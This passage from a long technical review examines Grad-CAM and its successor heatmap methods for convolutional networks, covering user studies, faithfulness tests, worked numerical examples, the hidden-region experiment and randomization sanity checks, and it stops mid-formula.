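Two studies recruited workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. In one, 43 workers saw maps made from photographs containing exactly two kinds of object and chose which of the two each map depicted. There were 90 pairs of image and class, four kinds of map for each pair, and nine ratings per map. The workers chose correctly 61.23% of the time with Guided Grad-CAM and 44.44% with guided backpropagation alone. They chose correctly 53.33% of the time with the deconvnet alone, and more often when its maps were multiplied by Grad-CAM. Guessing would give 50%, so the workers often couldn't tell which class a Guided Grad-CAM map depicted.

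The second study tested whether the maps helped people tell which of two networks to trust more. VGG-16 is more accurate than AlexNet on the PASCAL VOC 2007 photographs, with a mean average precision of 79.09 compared with 69.20. Selvaraju and colleagues picked photographs that both networks had classified correctly and showed 54 workers a map from each network. The workers rated the networks' relative reliability from −2 (AlexNet clearly better) to 2 (VGG-16 clearly better). The average rating was 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM and 1.00 with guided backpropagation.

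Most of the workers' preference for VGG-16 thus appeared even without Grad-CAM, when they saw maps that mainly redraw the input. They may have trusted VGG-16 because its maps looked cleaner. If so, they would also trust a poor network with attractive maps, and the study can't rule this out because it compared only two networks.

### Comparison with covering parts of the image

To test faithfulness, Selvaraju and colleagues used Zeiler and Fergus's grey-square method as a reference. They masked patches in 2,510 PASCAL photographs and recorded how much the score changed. They then compared the ranking of patches by score change with the ranking in each heatmap, using rank correlation, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

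| Heatmap | Average rank correlation with the masking results |
|---|---|
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.261 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.254 |
| c-MWP | 0.220 |
| CAM | 0.208 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.168 |

They conclude that Grad-CAM is more faithful to the model than all existing methods. Grad-CAM does rank highest in the table, but its correlation is low for a method described as faithful. By the usual formula, two methods that ranked five patches 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 3, 1, 5, 2, 4 would have a correlation of 0.3, higher than any in the table. Someone who used Grad-CAM to predict which patches matter to the network would often be wrong.

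Some of the disagreement may come from the masking maps used as the reference. Masking results depend on the size of the patch, and the researchers chose 35 × 35 pixels for their illustrations to balance sharpness and smoothness. Masking also shows which places lower the score, while Grad-CAM sets all of those to zero and so can't rank them. A low correlation isn't evidence that Grad-CAM is right, though it doesn't show which of the two methods is wrong.

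Another experiment used adversarial images, which have been changed too slightly for people to see but in a way that makes a network misclassify them. VGG-16 gave one altered photograph of a cat and a dog a probability above 0.9999 of being an airliner, and the probability of "boxer", the dog's breed, fell to about 10⁻²⁰. The Grad-CAM maps for the two animals still highlighted them. Selvaraju and colleagues count this as robustness, and it's useful if the aim is to find the dog. It is less reassuring as an explanation of the decision, because the rescaled map shows the dog brightly without showing that the network gave "boxer" almost no probability.

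### Captions and answers

The backward pass can start from any output that has a gradient. For a captioning network, Selvaraju and colleagues started from the log probability of the whole caption. When a caption mentioned a man and a pizza, the map highlighted both but not a woman nearby, whom the caption didn't mention.

For a network that answers questions about images, they started from the score of one answer. When the question was what colour a fire hydrant was, the map for "red" covered the red lower part and the map for "yellow" covered the yellow cap. They also compared the maps for 1,374 pairs of questions and images with records of where people looked to find the answer, though a match would not show that a map is faithful to the network. The correlation was 0.136, above the zero expected by chance but even lower than for the masking test.

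### Doctors and nurses

The best-known example in the paper is a classifier with a gender bias. Selvaraju and colleagues took the top 250 pictures for "doctor" and for "nurse" from an image search engine and trained a VGG-16 to tell them apart. It did well on other pictures from the same search but classified only 82% of the test set correctly. The Grad-CAM maps often highlighted the face and hair. The network misclassified several female doctors as nurses and several male nurses as doctors.

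The cause was the training pictures, in which 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. The researchers added female doctors and male nurses, kept the number of pictures per class the same, and retrained the model. It reached 90% accuracy on a more balanced test set, and in the examples they show, the maps now highlighted white coats, stethoscopes and short sleeves.

Here the heatmap led to a prediction that the researchers could test, and rebalancing the data had the expected effect. That is better evidence than a map that merely looks sensible, but it supports the diagnosis of gender bias more than it supports the heatmaps. The mistakes already suggested gender bias, and a count of the men and women in the training set would have too. Rebalancing would have helped even if the maps had highlighted something else. Covering the faces and running the first network again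 would have tested the maps directly.

### Still the default in 2026

Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues (2026), in *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision*, attribute Grad-CAM's wide use to its simplicity, its sensitivity to class and the range of networks it works on. It is especially common in medical imaging. *Brain Tumor Segmentation and Grading on MRI Using Deep Learning* describes it as the de facto baseline, used in 9 of the 19 studies from 2026 that the review covers. In *A scoping review of AI in the classification of oral cancer*, 31 of the 47 studies with any explanation method used Grad-CAM. For three-dimensional scans, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for 3D Medical Imaging* lists Grad-CAM and other CAM variants in 21 of 32 studies and LRP in five. However, *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* found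 that only 40 of 213 studies used any explanation method.

Few users of Grad-CAM test whether its maps are faithful, meaning that they show what the network relied on. *Explainable artificial intelligence in dental imaging* (Al-Hammad, Khatatbeh and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 61 studies, in which Grad-CAM accounted for 36 of 76 uses of an explanation method. Researchers in 56 of the studies considered whether the highlighted area was anatomically plausible or in the right place, but none tested faithfulness. Such tests are more common in fetal ultrasound, where *Uncertainty-Calibrated Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Fetal Ultrasound Plane Classification* (2026) found CAM-type maps in 48 of 78 studies and some quantitative test of faithfulness in 22.

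*Deep Learning for Deepfake Image Detection* (2026) compares Grad-CAM maps from two detectors for the same face. One map covers much of the upper face, and the other concentrates near the eyes. The paper warns against treating such a map as a verified marker of where someone altered the image.

Researchers have also applied Grad-CAM to vision transformers, although it was designed for convolutional networks. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and represents each patch as a list of numbers called a token. Its attention layers then mix information between tokens, and the standard design computes the class scores from one extra token that doesn't correspond to any patch. Because a vision transformer has no convolutional feature maps, the user has to decide which layer to use, which of its numbers to treat as feature maps, and which tokens' gradients to use as weights.

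Wall, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers*, count well over 100 plausible combinations for a single standard model. On one photograph of a terrier, some of the resulting maps highlighted the dog, some the surroundings, and some looked almost like a negative of the dog. Of the 175 papers they examined, 101 cited only Grad-CAM or related methods for convolutional networks. If researchers report only that they used Grad-CAM on a transformer, readers can't reproduce the heatmap or know whether the researchers chose it because it looked the most convincing.

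## Where Grad-CAM misplaces evidence, and the methods built to replace it, 2017 to 2026

Grad-CAM's weights have two sources of error. Gradients describe only the effect of small changes in an activation, and averaging them ignores where in the map they are high or low. Most replacements proposed since 2017 address only one of these errors.

### A place that counts against the class

Suppose a class score is a weighted sum of the eight activations in two feature maps, each with its own weight. A network works this way if its last convolutional layer feeds a single fully connected layer without pooling. The gradient of the score with respect to each activation is that activation's weight.

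| | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map 1, activations | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Map 1, gradients | −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Map 2, activations | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Map 2, gradients | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Grad-CAM | 2 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Activations times gradients, added over both maps | −4 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

The score is −4 + 2 + 4 = 2. Grad-CAM averages the gradients to 0.5 for map 1 and 0.75 for map 2. The average for map 1 is positive only because of three cells where the map is inactive. As a result, the top-left cell looks strongest, even though setting its activation to zero would raise the score from 2 to 6. The two bottom cells look equally important, but one contributes twice as much to the score as the other.

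Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, identified this error and proposed leaving out the averaging. Their method, HiResCAM, multiplies each activation by its own gradient and adds the products over all feature maps, as in the last row of the table. This is gradient times input with the feature maps as the input, so in a ReLU network it matches the relevance LRP-0 assigns to that layer's cells.

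If a network's last convolutional layer feeds a single fully connected layer, the values in a HiResCAM map before the final ReLU are guaranteed to add up to the class score, apart from the bias. Each value is also exactly the amount the score would drop if the activations in that cell were set to zero.

CAM, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM all give the same map on networks with global average pooling before the fully connected layer, such as ResNets, GoogLeNet and DenseNets. The averaging error therefore doesn't occur at the last convolutional layer of these networks, but it can occur at earlier layers and in networks such as VGG-16 that have several fully connected layers. Draelos and Carin say that HiResCAM has no guarantee in those cases either. In the earlier example with a score of ReLU(F₁ − 0.75) + ReLU(F₂), all cells of a map have the same gradient, so HiResCAM makes the same mistake as Grad-CAM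 and assigns 1 to a cell whose removal lowers the score by only 0.25.

Draelos and Carin compared the methods on PASCAL VOC 2012 photographs, using versions of ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 altered to end without pooling. They report that the average distance from the locations the network used was 0 for HiResCAM in every class, and between 0.63 and 3.03 for Grad-CAM. The HiResCAM distance had to be 0, because by their proof its map is itself the reference. The Grad-CAM distances do show that averaging changes the maps of real photographs.

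Grad-CAM's maps nevertheless overlapped more with the objects' outlines, scoring 31.8% against 29.1% on the ResNet and 29.4% against 28.9% on the DenseNet. A benchmark based on outlines would therefore rank Grad-CAM higher despite its known error. In a separate comparison of 250 pairs of maps, 42 crowdworkers mostly judged Grad-CAM's highlights to be bigger, smoother and more focused on the object.

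The error can also make a sound network look faulty. In two chest scan examples, HiResCAM highlighted the lungs for lung abnormalities, while Grad-CAM highlighted the body wall and the heart. A doctor who saw only the Grad-CAM maps might have rejected a network that based its predictions on the right organ.

### Highlighting what the network cannot see

Averaging can also highlight regions that have no effect on the score. *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls* (Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau, 2024) demonstrated this with networks whose output cannot depend on part of the image.

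Their theorem concerns a small network with one convolutional layer, a ReLU, max pooling and one fully connected layer. All weights are random, except that those connected to the lower half of the pooled feature maps are zero. If the layer has more than 20 filters, the expected Grad-CAM value at a cell is at least

((V − 20)/√V) · √(h′w′/16π) · (τ²/hw) · ‖m‖

Here V is the number of filters, h × w and h′ × w′ are the sizes of the feature maps before and after pooling, and τ is the spread of the random weights. The last factor, ‖m‖, is the length of the vector of pixel values in the image patch at that cell. The bound is positive wherever the patch isn't completely black, and it is the same in the hidden and visible halves.

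The random weights are as likely to be negative as positive, so the expected value in the hidden half is zero before Grad-CAM's final ReLU. The ReLU then sets the negative values to zero, which makes the average positive. This positive average doesn't mean that Grad-CAM highlights the hidden half in most such networks. The theorem shows only that nothing in the method keeps the hidden half at zero. It also covers only untrained networks, so the researchers then trained one.

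They used a VGG-16 without its last max pooling layer, so the final feature maps had 14 × 14 cells. They fixed the first fully connected layer's weights for the bottom nine rows of cells at zero throughout training. Cells in the top five rows still depend on some pixels below them, but the bottom 54 rows of pixels, or 24% of the image, cannot affect the output. The network's top-5 accuracy on ImageNet was 87.0%, compared with 90.4% for the same network without this constraint.

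The researchers then made two sets of 100 test images. Each image had one animal in the visible part and another of the same kind in the hidden part. For STACK-MIX they joined strips from two ImageNet photographs, and for STACK-GEN they used the image generator DALL·E 3. They defined a heatmap's strength as the square root of the sum of its squared values, and calculated the strength in the hidden part as a percentage of the strength of the whole map. A map of uniform brightness would score 49%.

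| Method | STACK-MIX | STACK-GEN |
|---|---|---|
| HiResCAM | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Score-CAM | 19.9% | 18.5% |
| Ablation-CAM | 21.0% | 20.8% |
| Grad-CAM | 22.7% | 21.6% |
| XGrad-CAM | 23.8% | 22.8% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8% | 28.5% |
| Opti-CAM | 32.7% | 32.0% |
| Eigen-CAM | 51.7% | 55.8% |

All the methods except HiResCAM use a single weight for each feature map. The convolutional filters are the same everywhere in the image, so the hidden animal activates much the same maps as the visible one. If a map responds to fur and the visible animal gives it a positive weight, the hidden animal's fur lights up too. The percentages show that a bright area in these maps doesn't prove the network used that part of the image. They don't measure how often this error happens in ordinary photographs, because the test images make it especially likely. An extended abstract by Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau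 presented the same results at the IJCAI conference in 2025.

HiResCAM scores zero because the gradient is exactly zero in the blocked cells. However, its enlarged map is blank over the bottom 61% of the image, although only 24% is hidden. The 37% in between can influence the score through the cells above it. HiResCAM puts the evidence in the right cells, but enlarging the map treats each cell as if it depended only on the pixels directly beneath it.

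### Changing how the gradients are combined

The table below shows the results of applying Grad-CAM's main successors to the example with a score of 2. Here f is an activation, g is its gradient, S is the class score, and sums run over the cells of one feature map. The values are from before the final ReLU. The top-right cell is 0 in every case, and the overall scale doesn't matter because programs rescale the maps.

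| Method | Weight of a feature map | Top left | Bottom left | Bottom right | Passes through the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Mean of g | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 forward, 1 backward |
| HiResCAM | g, separately for each cell | −4 | 2 | 4 | 1 forward, 1 backward |
| Grad-CAM++ | Σ ReLU(g) / (2 + g Σf) | 2 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 1 forward, 1 backward |
| XGrad-CAM | Σ fg / Σf | −4 | 3 | 3 | 1 forward, 1 backward |
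| LayerCAM | ReLU(g), separately for each cell | 0 | 2 | 4 | 1 forward, 1 backward |
| Ablation-CAM | (S − score without the map) / S | −8 | 6 | 6 | 1 forward, plus 1 for each map |
| Eigen-CAM | The map's entry in the first principal component | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 forward |

The first of these, *Grad-CAM++* (Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues, 2017), aims to correct Grad-CAM's tendency to miss some objects when a picture contains several of the same class. The paper describes three feature maps of 80 cells that respond to different parts of the scene and are active in 15, 4 and 2 cells. If every active cell has a gradient of 1, Grad-CAM's weights are 15/80, 4/80 and 2/80, so the smaller patches fade from the heatmap. Grad-CAM++ instead calculates each map's weight by multiplying the positive gradient at each cell by a separate coefficient and adding the results. The coefficients are derived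 from second and third derivatives, which reduce to the formula in the table if the class score passes through an exponential function.

Lerma and Lucas (2022), in *Grad-CAM++ is Equivalent to Grad-CAM With Positive Gradients*, found several faults in the derivation of Grad-CAM++. It starts from one equation per class but solves for a coefficient in every cell, so there are infinitely many solutions. It also treats the coefficients as constants while differentiating, although they depend on the activations. They compare this to solving αx = x² by differentiating both sides and concluding that α = 2x. The choice of an exponential function is also arbitrary, and a different function would change the coefficients.

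In practice the coefficients hardly vary. For a sample image in VGG-16, g Σf mostly lay between −0.2 and 0.15, so the coefficients 1/(2 + g Σf) were all close to ½. The same was true of 10,000 other photographs, except for outliers as extreme as −1,398,101 where the denominator came close to zero. With coefficients of ½, the three maps in the example above get weights of 7.5, 2 and 1, in the same proportion as Grad-CAM's, so the smaller patches fade just as much. The formula does help when the gradients are large. With gradients of 1, the weights are 0.88, 0.67 and 0.5.

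That leaves the restriction to positive gradients. Lerma and Lucas darkened each photograph outside the highlighted area and recorded the probability of the correct class. Compared with Grad-CAM, the probability was 1.24 times as high with Grad-CAM++ and 1.16 times as high with a version of Grad-CAM that only drops negative gradients. When they took gradients of the probability instead of the score, the ratios were 1.27 and 1.25. Most of the improvement therefore comes from dropping negative gradients. But in the worked example, dropping them makes the averaging error worse, because the −1 at the top left is the only gradient that matters in map 1. The top-left cell is 1.3 times as bright as the next-brightest cells with Grad-CAM and 2.7 times as bright with Grad-CAM++.

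XGrad-CAM instead gives the gradients more weight where the map is active. In the formula as *Cluster-CAM* (2023) gives it, each gradient is weighted by its cell's share of the map's total activation. Map 1 then gets a weight of −1, and the top-left cell gets the correct value of −4. The heatmap adds up to 2, the class score, as it always does when the score is a weighted sum of the activations without a bias. The total is correct, but XGrad-CAM still spreads the contribution within each map in proportion to the activations, so the bottom cells get 3 and 3 instead of 2 and 4. In the hidden-region test, it did slightly worse than Grad-CAM.

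LayerCAM keeps a separate weight for each cell, like HiResCAM, but sets negative gradients to zero first. The two methods give different results when feature maps contribute to a cell with opposite signs. If one map contributes 3 and another −5, HiResCAM adds them to get −2 and leaves the cell dark, while LayerCAM drops the −5 and gives the cell a score of 3. LayerCAM can therefore differ from CAM even on networks with global average pooling. Taimeskhanov and colleagues did not include LayerCAM in their experiment, but it would also give the blocked cells a score of zero because the gradients there are zero.

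The main purpose of LayerCAM is to make the finer grids of earlier layers usable. Qiu, Jin and Zhang (2023), in *Empowering CAM-Based Methods with Capability to Generate Fine-Grained and High-Faithfulness Explanations*, tested this on VGG-16 by blurring the half of each image's pixels that ranked lowest in the heatmap. With maps from the fourth pooling layer, the probability of the class fell by an average of 45% for Grad-CAM and 24% for LayerCAM. At the second pooling layer, the drops were 84% and 31%. Grad-CAM's single weight per feature map evidently works badly in early layers, where one map may respond to edges all over the picture. Qiu and colleagues reduced the drop to about 20% by computing Grad-CAM at the last layer and passing the result down with the z-plus rule from layer-wise relevance propagation.

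### How much of the gradient to keep

Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2026), in *SVD-Fusion CAM*, describe Grad-CAM and HiResCAM as two ends of a scale. They arrange the gradients in a table with one row per cell and one column per feature map. Grad-CAM replaces every value in a column with the column's average, which amounts to assuming that a feature map is equally relevant in every cell. HiResCAM keeps the whole table. Their method uses singular value decomposition to break the table into patterns, ordered by how much of the table each accounts for, and keeps only the first few.

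They prove that Grad-CAM's approximation is never closer to the true gradients than the best single pattern. In the worked example, the squared error is 5.75 for Grad-CAM, 1.46 for the best pattern and zero for HiResCAM. The best pattern alone gives −1.67 at the top left, 2.15 at the bottom left and 3.32 at the bottom right. All three signs are right and the bottom cells are in the right order, but the values no longer match the contributions.

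The intermediate choice also localized better than either extreme. The localization score is the share of a map's brightness inside the annotated region divided by the region's share of the image, so a uniform map scores 1. On brain scans with marked tumours, the intermediate choice scored 2.19 at a single layer, compared with 2.02 for HiResCAM and 1.65 for Grad-CAM. On PASCAL VOC photographs, the scores were 1.72, 1.63 and 1.53. The first pattern accounts for only 30–35% of the squared gradients, and the first five for 63–69%. The method places highlights better by discarding much of what the gradients contain, so its maps are not more faithful to the network just because they localize better.

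Better weights can't make up for a coarse grid, either. A tumour that covers 3% of the image takes up about one and a half cells of a 7 × 7 grid. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues argue that a target needs to span about four cells before the brightest point can reliably fall inside it. In their tests, adding a finer layer stopped helping once the target spanned somewhere between 3.3 and 4.5 cells.

### Measuring the effect of a feature map

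All gradient-based methods estimate how the class score would change if a feature map changed. Ablation-CAM, which Desai and Ramaswamy introduced in 2020, measures the change directly by setting each map to zero and running the rest of the network again. The map's weight is the resulting drop in the class score divided by the original score, so each weight comes from an intervention on the whole map.

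Ablation-CAM corrects the error that HiResCAM leaves in place. With the score ReLU(F₁ − 0.75) + ReLU(F₂) = 1.25, removing map 1 lowers the score by 0.25 and removing map 2 lowers it by 1, so the weights are 0.2 and 0.8. The heatmap has 0.8 at the top left and 1.6 in each bottom cell. Removing those activations one at a time lowers the score by 0.25, 0.5 and 0.5, in the same proportions as the heatmap. But Ablation-CAM doesn't measure how much each location within a map contributes. In the first worked example, it gives both bottom cells a 6, although one contributes 2 and the other 4. In the hidden-region test, it did little better than Grad-CAM.

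Dividing by the original score can also give a weight the wrong sign, because raw class scores can be negative. If removing a map lowers the score from −2 to −5, that map supported the class, but its weight is (−2 + 5)/−2 = −1.5. This is mainly a risk when the user asks about a class the network did not predict.

Ablation-CAM needs one extra forward pass per feature map, so it takes 512 passes at the last convolutional layer of VGG-16 and 2,048 at that of ResNet-50, although only the layers above the ablated one have to run again. A later version, Ablation-CAM++, saves time by removing maps in groups.

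Removing maps one at a time misses duplicated evidence. If either of two maps is enough to hold the score at 1, removing just one changes nothing, and both get a weight of 0. Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors, avoid this. A map's Shapley value is its effect on the score when the maps are added one by one, averaged over every possible order, so the two duplicate maps get 0.5 each. When the score is a plain sum, as in the first worked example, the Shapley values equal the measured drops, −4 for map 1 and 6 for map 2.

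An exact calculation would need the score for every combination of maps, and 512 maps have about 10¹⁵⁴ combinations. Researchers therefore use approximations, and Eshghi and colleagues describe two. LIFT-CAM compares the activations with a set of reference activations and passes the differences backward through the network. Cai's ShapleyCAM adds second derivatives to the gradients. Both avoid a separate run for every map, but they lose the direct measurement that made ablation attractive. LIFT-CAM's result also depends on the choice of reference.

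### Masking the image instead

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Score-CAM*, also replaced gradients with forward passes, but they change the image rather than the feature maps:

1. Enlarge a feature map to the size of the image and rescale its values to run from 0 to 1.
2. Multiply the image by this mask, which darkens the places where the map is weak.
3. Run the masked image through the network and record the class score.
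4. Repeat for every map, then turn the scores into weights with a softmax.

Score-CAM measures the score that remains when the network sees mainly the area where one map is active. If a map responds to both a dog and the lawn, the network sees both, so the map's weight can't separate them. The softmax then distorts the weights by giving a map that scores 2 higher a weight 7.4 times as large. It also makes every weight positive, so no map can count against the class. After a ReLU the activations aren't negative either, so any place where a map is active gets at least a little brightness. This helps explain why Score-CAM highlights hidden regions, even though it had the lowest figures among the methods with one weight per map.

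Opti-CAM searches for the combination of maps whose mask gives the highest class score. In the hidden-region test it did worse than Score-CAM, with about 32%. Because the hidden area doesn't affect the network's output, the mask can stay bright there without lowering the score that the search maximizes.

Score-CAM needs a full forward pass for every feature map. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues found it about eight times slower than the gradient methods on their equipment. Several later methods reduce the computation. Cluster-CAM groups similar maps. ReciproCAM masks locations in the feature maps instead of the image, and was 148 times faster than Score-CAM according to figures that Eshghi and colleagues cite.

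Dekdegue, Garouani and colleagues (2026) argue in *Fusion-CAM* that gradient methods produce noisy maps that cover only parts of the object, while masking methods cover more of it but blur the boundaries. Their method removes the weakest values from a Grad-CAM map, combines it with a Score-CAM map, and makes the result brightest where the combined map agrees with Score-CAM. It scored better than either method alone on their tests. However, agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because Grad-CAM and Score-CAM both sum the same feature maps. In the hidden-region experiment, both methods highlighted the same area, so a rule that rewards agreement would have kept it.

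### Explaining no class, or the difference between two

Eigen-CAM displays the first principal component of the activations, which is the combination of feature maps that captures the most activity, without using gradients or scores. In the worked example, that component is map 1 alone, whose squared activations add up to 16, compared with 8 for map 2. The heatmap therefore shows only the top-left cell, which is the only cell that counts against the class.

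Eigen-CAM doesn't use the class in its calculation, so it returns the same map for "dog" and "cat". Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues confirmed that its maps barely changed when they randomized the classifier's final layer. Its maps also scored higher than a uniform map in the hidden-region test. Eigen-CAM may still be useful for finding objects, but it can't explain why the network chose one class over another.

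Finer-CAM applies an existing method, such as Grad-CAM or Score-CAM, to the difference between two class scores instead of a single score. For two similar species of bird, shared features such as wings and feathers largely cancel out, leaving the features that distinguish the species. In the CAM example from earlier, class A's map was 8, 0, −2, −2 and class B's was −4, 0, 2, 2. Their difference is 12, 0, −4, −4, and its mean of 1 is the gap between the two scores.

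Because changes shared by both classes cancel out, this also avoids CAM's problem of producing different maps for two networks with the same probabilities. With Grad-CAM, it still takes one forward and one backward pass. Eshghi and colleagues report that Finer-CAM improved localization on photographs of birds and cars when combined with Grad-CAM, LayerCAM or Score-CAM. The user has to choose the second class, and the explanation is useful only if that class is a plausible alternative.

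### What 57 methods have settled

Eshghi and colleagues reviewed 57 papers that introduce or analyse methods of this kind. They recommend Grad-CAM and similar methods as a quick first check, because they are the fastest and easiest to use. Methods based on masking or on dividing up the score often do better on tests of faithfulness or localization, but they need more computation or are harder to design. No method in the review combines guaranteed faithfulness, fine detail, low computation and applicability to any network. Newer methods aren't consistently better. In one comparison on VGG-16, a method could score better on the deletion test, which removes the highlighted pixels, without scoring better on the insertion test, which restores them.

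The review also treats localization and faithfulness as separate goals, and notes that the methods measure different things. Grad-CAM estimates which feature maps would raise a class score if they were slightly stronger, Ablation-CAM measures how the score changes when they are removed, and Finer-CAM compares two classes. Two methods can therefore produce different heatmaps without either being wrong.

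Researchers still haven't agreed on how to test the maps. They use different layers, thresholds and ways of removing pixels, so most published scores can't be compared. Eshghi and colleagues propose that every paper report these choices, along with the number of forward and backward passes. They also want more experiments that change the image to test whether the highlighted evidence was necessary for the decision.

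The review included papers only from certain publishers and conferences, and its 57 papers leave out HiResCAM, XGrad-CAM and the hidden-region study. These are important omissions from a review that discusses faithfulness. HiResCAM is the only method in this section that has been proved faithful for a common type of network, and in the hidden-region study most of its rivals highlighted parts of the image that the network could not use.

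## Randomizing the network to test the heatmap, 2018 to 2026

If a heatmap explains what a network has learned, it should change when that learning is destroyed. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested this by randomization in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, made a new heatmap for the same picture, and compared it with the original. If the two maps are alike, the method can't help find faults in the network, because its map depends little on what the network has learned.

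They compared heatmaps with the output of an edge detector, a program that marks abrupt changes in brightness. An edge detector uses no network and no training data, so it can't explain a classification. But its output looked strikingly like the maps from guided backpropagation, and many of the edges lay on the object named in the label. A viewer who expects an explanation can easily mistake the edge detector's output for one. In another example, guided backpropagation produced almost indistinguishable maps of an X-ray for a network trained to estimate children's bone age and for the same network with random weights.

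### Random weights and shuffled labels

Adebayo and colleagues ran the test in three forms:

- Cascading randomization starts with the last layer and works down until every weight is random. For Inception v3, a network that classifies ImageNet photographs, this took 17 stages.
- Independent randomization replaces the weights of one layer at a time and keeps the trained weights everywhere else, to find out which layers a heatmap depends on.
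- The shuffled-label test compares the trained network with a second one, trained on the same pictures with their labels randomly reassigned. The second network can only memorize. It got more than 95% of its training pictures "right" but did no better than guessing on new ones.

Besides Inception v3, they used a small convolutional network and a fully connected network. They trained both on the MNIST digits and on Fashion MNIST, a similar set of small clothing images. They ran the shuffled-label tests only on these two small networks.

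They measured the similarity of two maps in four ways. The first two were Spearman rank correlations, which compare the order of the pixels from lowest to highest, calculated once with the signs and once on absolute values. For ImageNet pictures they added the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares averages and patterns patch by patch, and a correlation between summaries of the edge directions in each map. To calibrate the measures, they compared heatmaps with random noise, and the average over 50 pictures was within 0.005 of zero on all four.

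The tests covered integrated gradients, a method that averages the gradient along a path from a blank picture to the real one and multiplies that average by the difference between the two pictures.

| Method | Random weights, from the top down | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Changes | Changes substantially |
| Grad-CAM | Changes | Changes and becomes more disconnected |
| Gradient times input, integrated gradients | Signs change almost at once, but the object's outline remains | Signs change, but the digit's shape remains |
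| Guided backpropagation | Hardly changes | Changes somewhat, but still highlights most of the digit |

Adebayo and colleagues concluded that the gradient and Grad-CAM pass, while guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM fail.

Grad-CAM passes the randomization test partly because Inception v3 ends with global average pooling. Grad-CAM's weights therefore come directly from the last layer, and randomizing that layer replaces them.

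Grad-CAM's pass is also less clear-cut, because by SSIM its maps stayed about as similar to the originals as those of the two methods that failed. One possible reason is that Grad-CAM's final ReLU leaves large areas at zero, and SSIM gives a similarity of 1 wherever both maps are blank, whatever happens in the highlighted area.

### When the outline comes from the picture

Methods that multiply by the input pass or fail depending on whether the comparison includes the signs of the heatmap values. Suppose an image has four black background pixels with a value of 0 and four white digit pixels with a value of 1. The gradients at the digit's pixels are 2, −1, 1 and −2 in the trained network, and 1, 2, −2 and −1 after randomization. With signs, the rank correlation between the two gradient-times-input maps is 0, as it should be for unrelated gradients. With absolute values it is 0.78, because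 both maps are zero in the background, where the input is zero, and bright on the digit.

The 0.78 comes entirely from the picture. This is also why a viewer can still make out a bird in such a map after many layers of Inception v3 have been randomized. In *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) measured the effect on an Inception network by leaving out the final multiplication in integrated gradients. This roughly halved the SSIM between the maps before and after randomization, and the maps looked like noise from the third randomized layer onward. They recommend comparing maps with and without the multiplication.

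When a language model that classified film reviews as positive or negative was randomized, the attributions from both versions of integrated gradients changed almost completely. The model represents each word as a long list of numbers, and adding up their positive and negative values removes most of the input's structure. Results from photographs may therefore not hold for text.

Even the plain gradient can act as an edge detector in a very simple network. Adebayo and colleagues analysed one with a single random 3 × 3 filter, a ReLU and a sum over all positions. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine units around it are active. In an evenly bright area, the same units are active around every pixel, so the gradient is constant. It changes only near an edge. A heatmap can therefore look meaningful partly because of convolution itself, even before any training.

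### A correction, and why guided backpropagation ignores the upper layers

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* originally reported, incorrectly, that guided backpropagation maps did not change at all, however many layers were randomized. In a correction published with the code, Adebayo states that the maps do become distorted when the lower layers are randomized. They still don't respond to the weights of the higher layers, and the map from a completely random network still looks much like the input picture. Adebayo considers the paper's findings unchanged, but the correction does change what the failure means, because guided backpropagation depends on some of what the network has learned, though not on the layers that turn features into a class.

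Nie and colleagues had predicted this pattern a few months before the paper appeared. Besides proving that guided backpropagation redraws the input in a small random network, they made an argument about the fully connected layers of the trained VGG-16. They plotted the weights entering two randomly chosen neurons in the first of these layers and found nearly the same bell curve for both. They took this to mean that guided backpropagation produces almost the same picture from any neuron in that layer. The layers above only set how much of each picture is added, and the backward ReLU removes the negative amounts. Since the pictures are nearly identical, random weights in the upper layers can change the brightness of the map but not its content.

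They checked this on a photograph of a tabby cat. First they loaded VGG-16's trained weights up to a certain layer and left the later layers random. As they loaded more convolutional layers, more of the background disappeared from the map. Once they had loaded the first layer of the last convolutional block, loading the rest made almost no difference. Then they randomized one layer at a time. Randomizing the first layer blurred the map, but it stayed clean when they randomized a layer in the last block. These pictures contradict the claim of complete invariance and are consistent with the correction.

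Small convolutional filters also make the input easier to copy. The copy improves as more filters contribute, and fewer filters are needed when each has fewer inputs. A 3 × 3 filter on a colour picture has only 27 inputs, so Nie and colleagues estimate that a few thousand filters at most are enough for a close copy. In a fully connected network, every unit takes in the whole picture. Such a network, with 70,000 hidden units and a picture of just 64 × 64 pixels, still produced a worse copy than a convolutional network with 64 filters. The deconvolutional network's copies have an odd texture because max pooling selects active units imperfectly.

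Sixt and colleagues found that most of the rules used in layer-wise relevance propagation ignore the later layers, as guided backpropagation does.

### Random noise gets the best score

Researchers soon began using the test to rank methods, treating a bigger change in the heatmap as a better result. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, argue that this is a mistake. Several of them helped develop LRP, which does badly in such rankings, but their main argument is mathematical and doesn't depend on LRP.

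For one patch in two heatmaps A and B, SSIM contains the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

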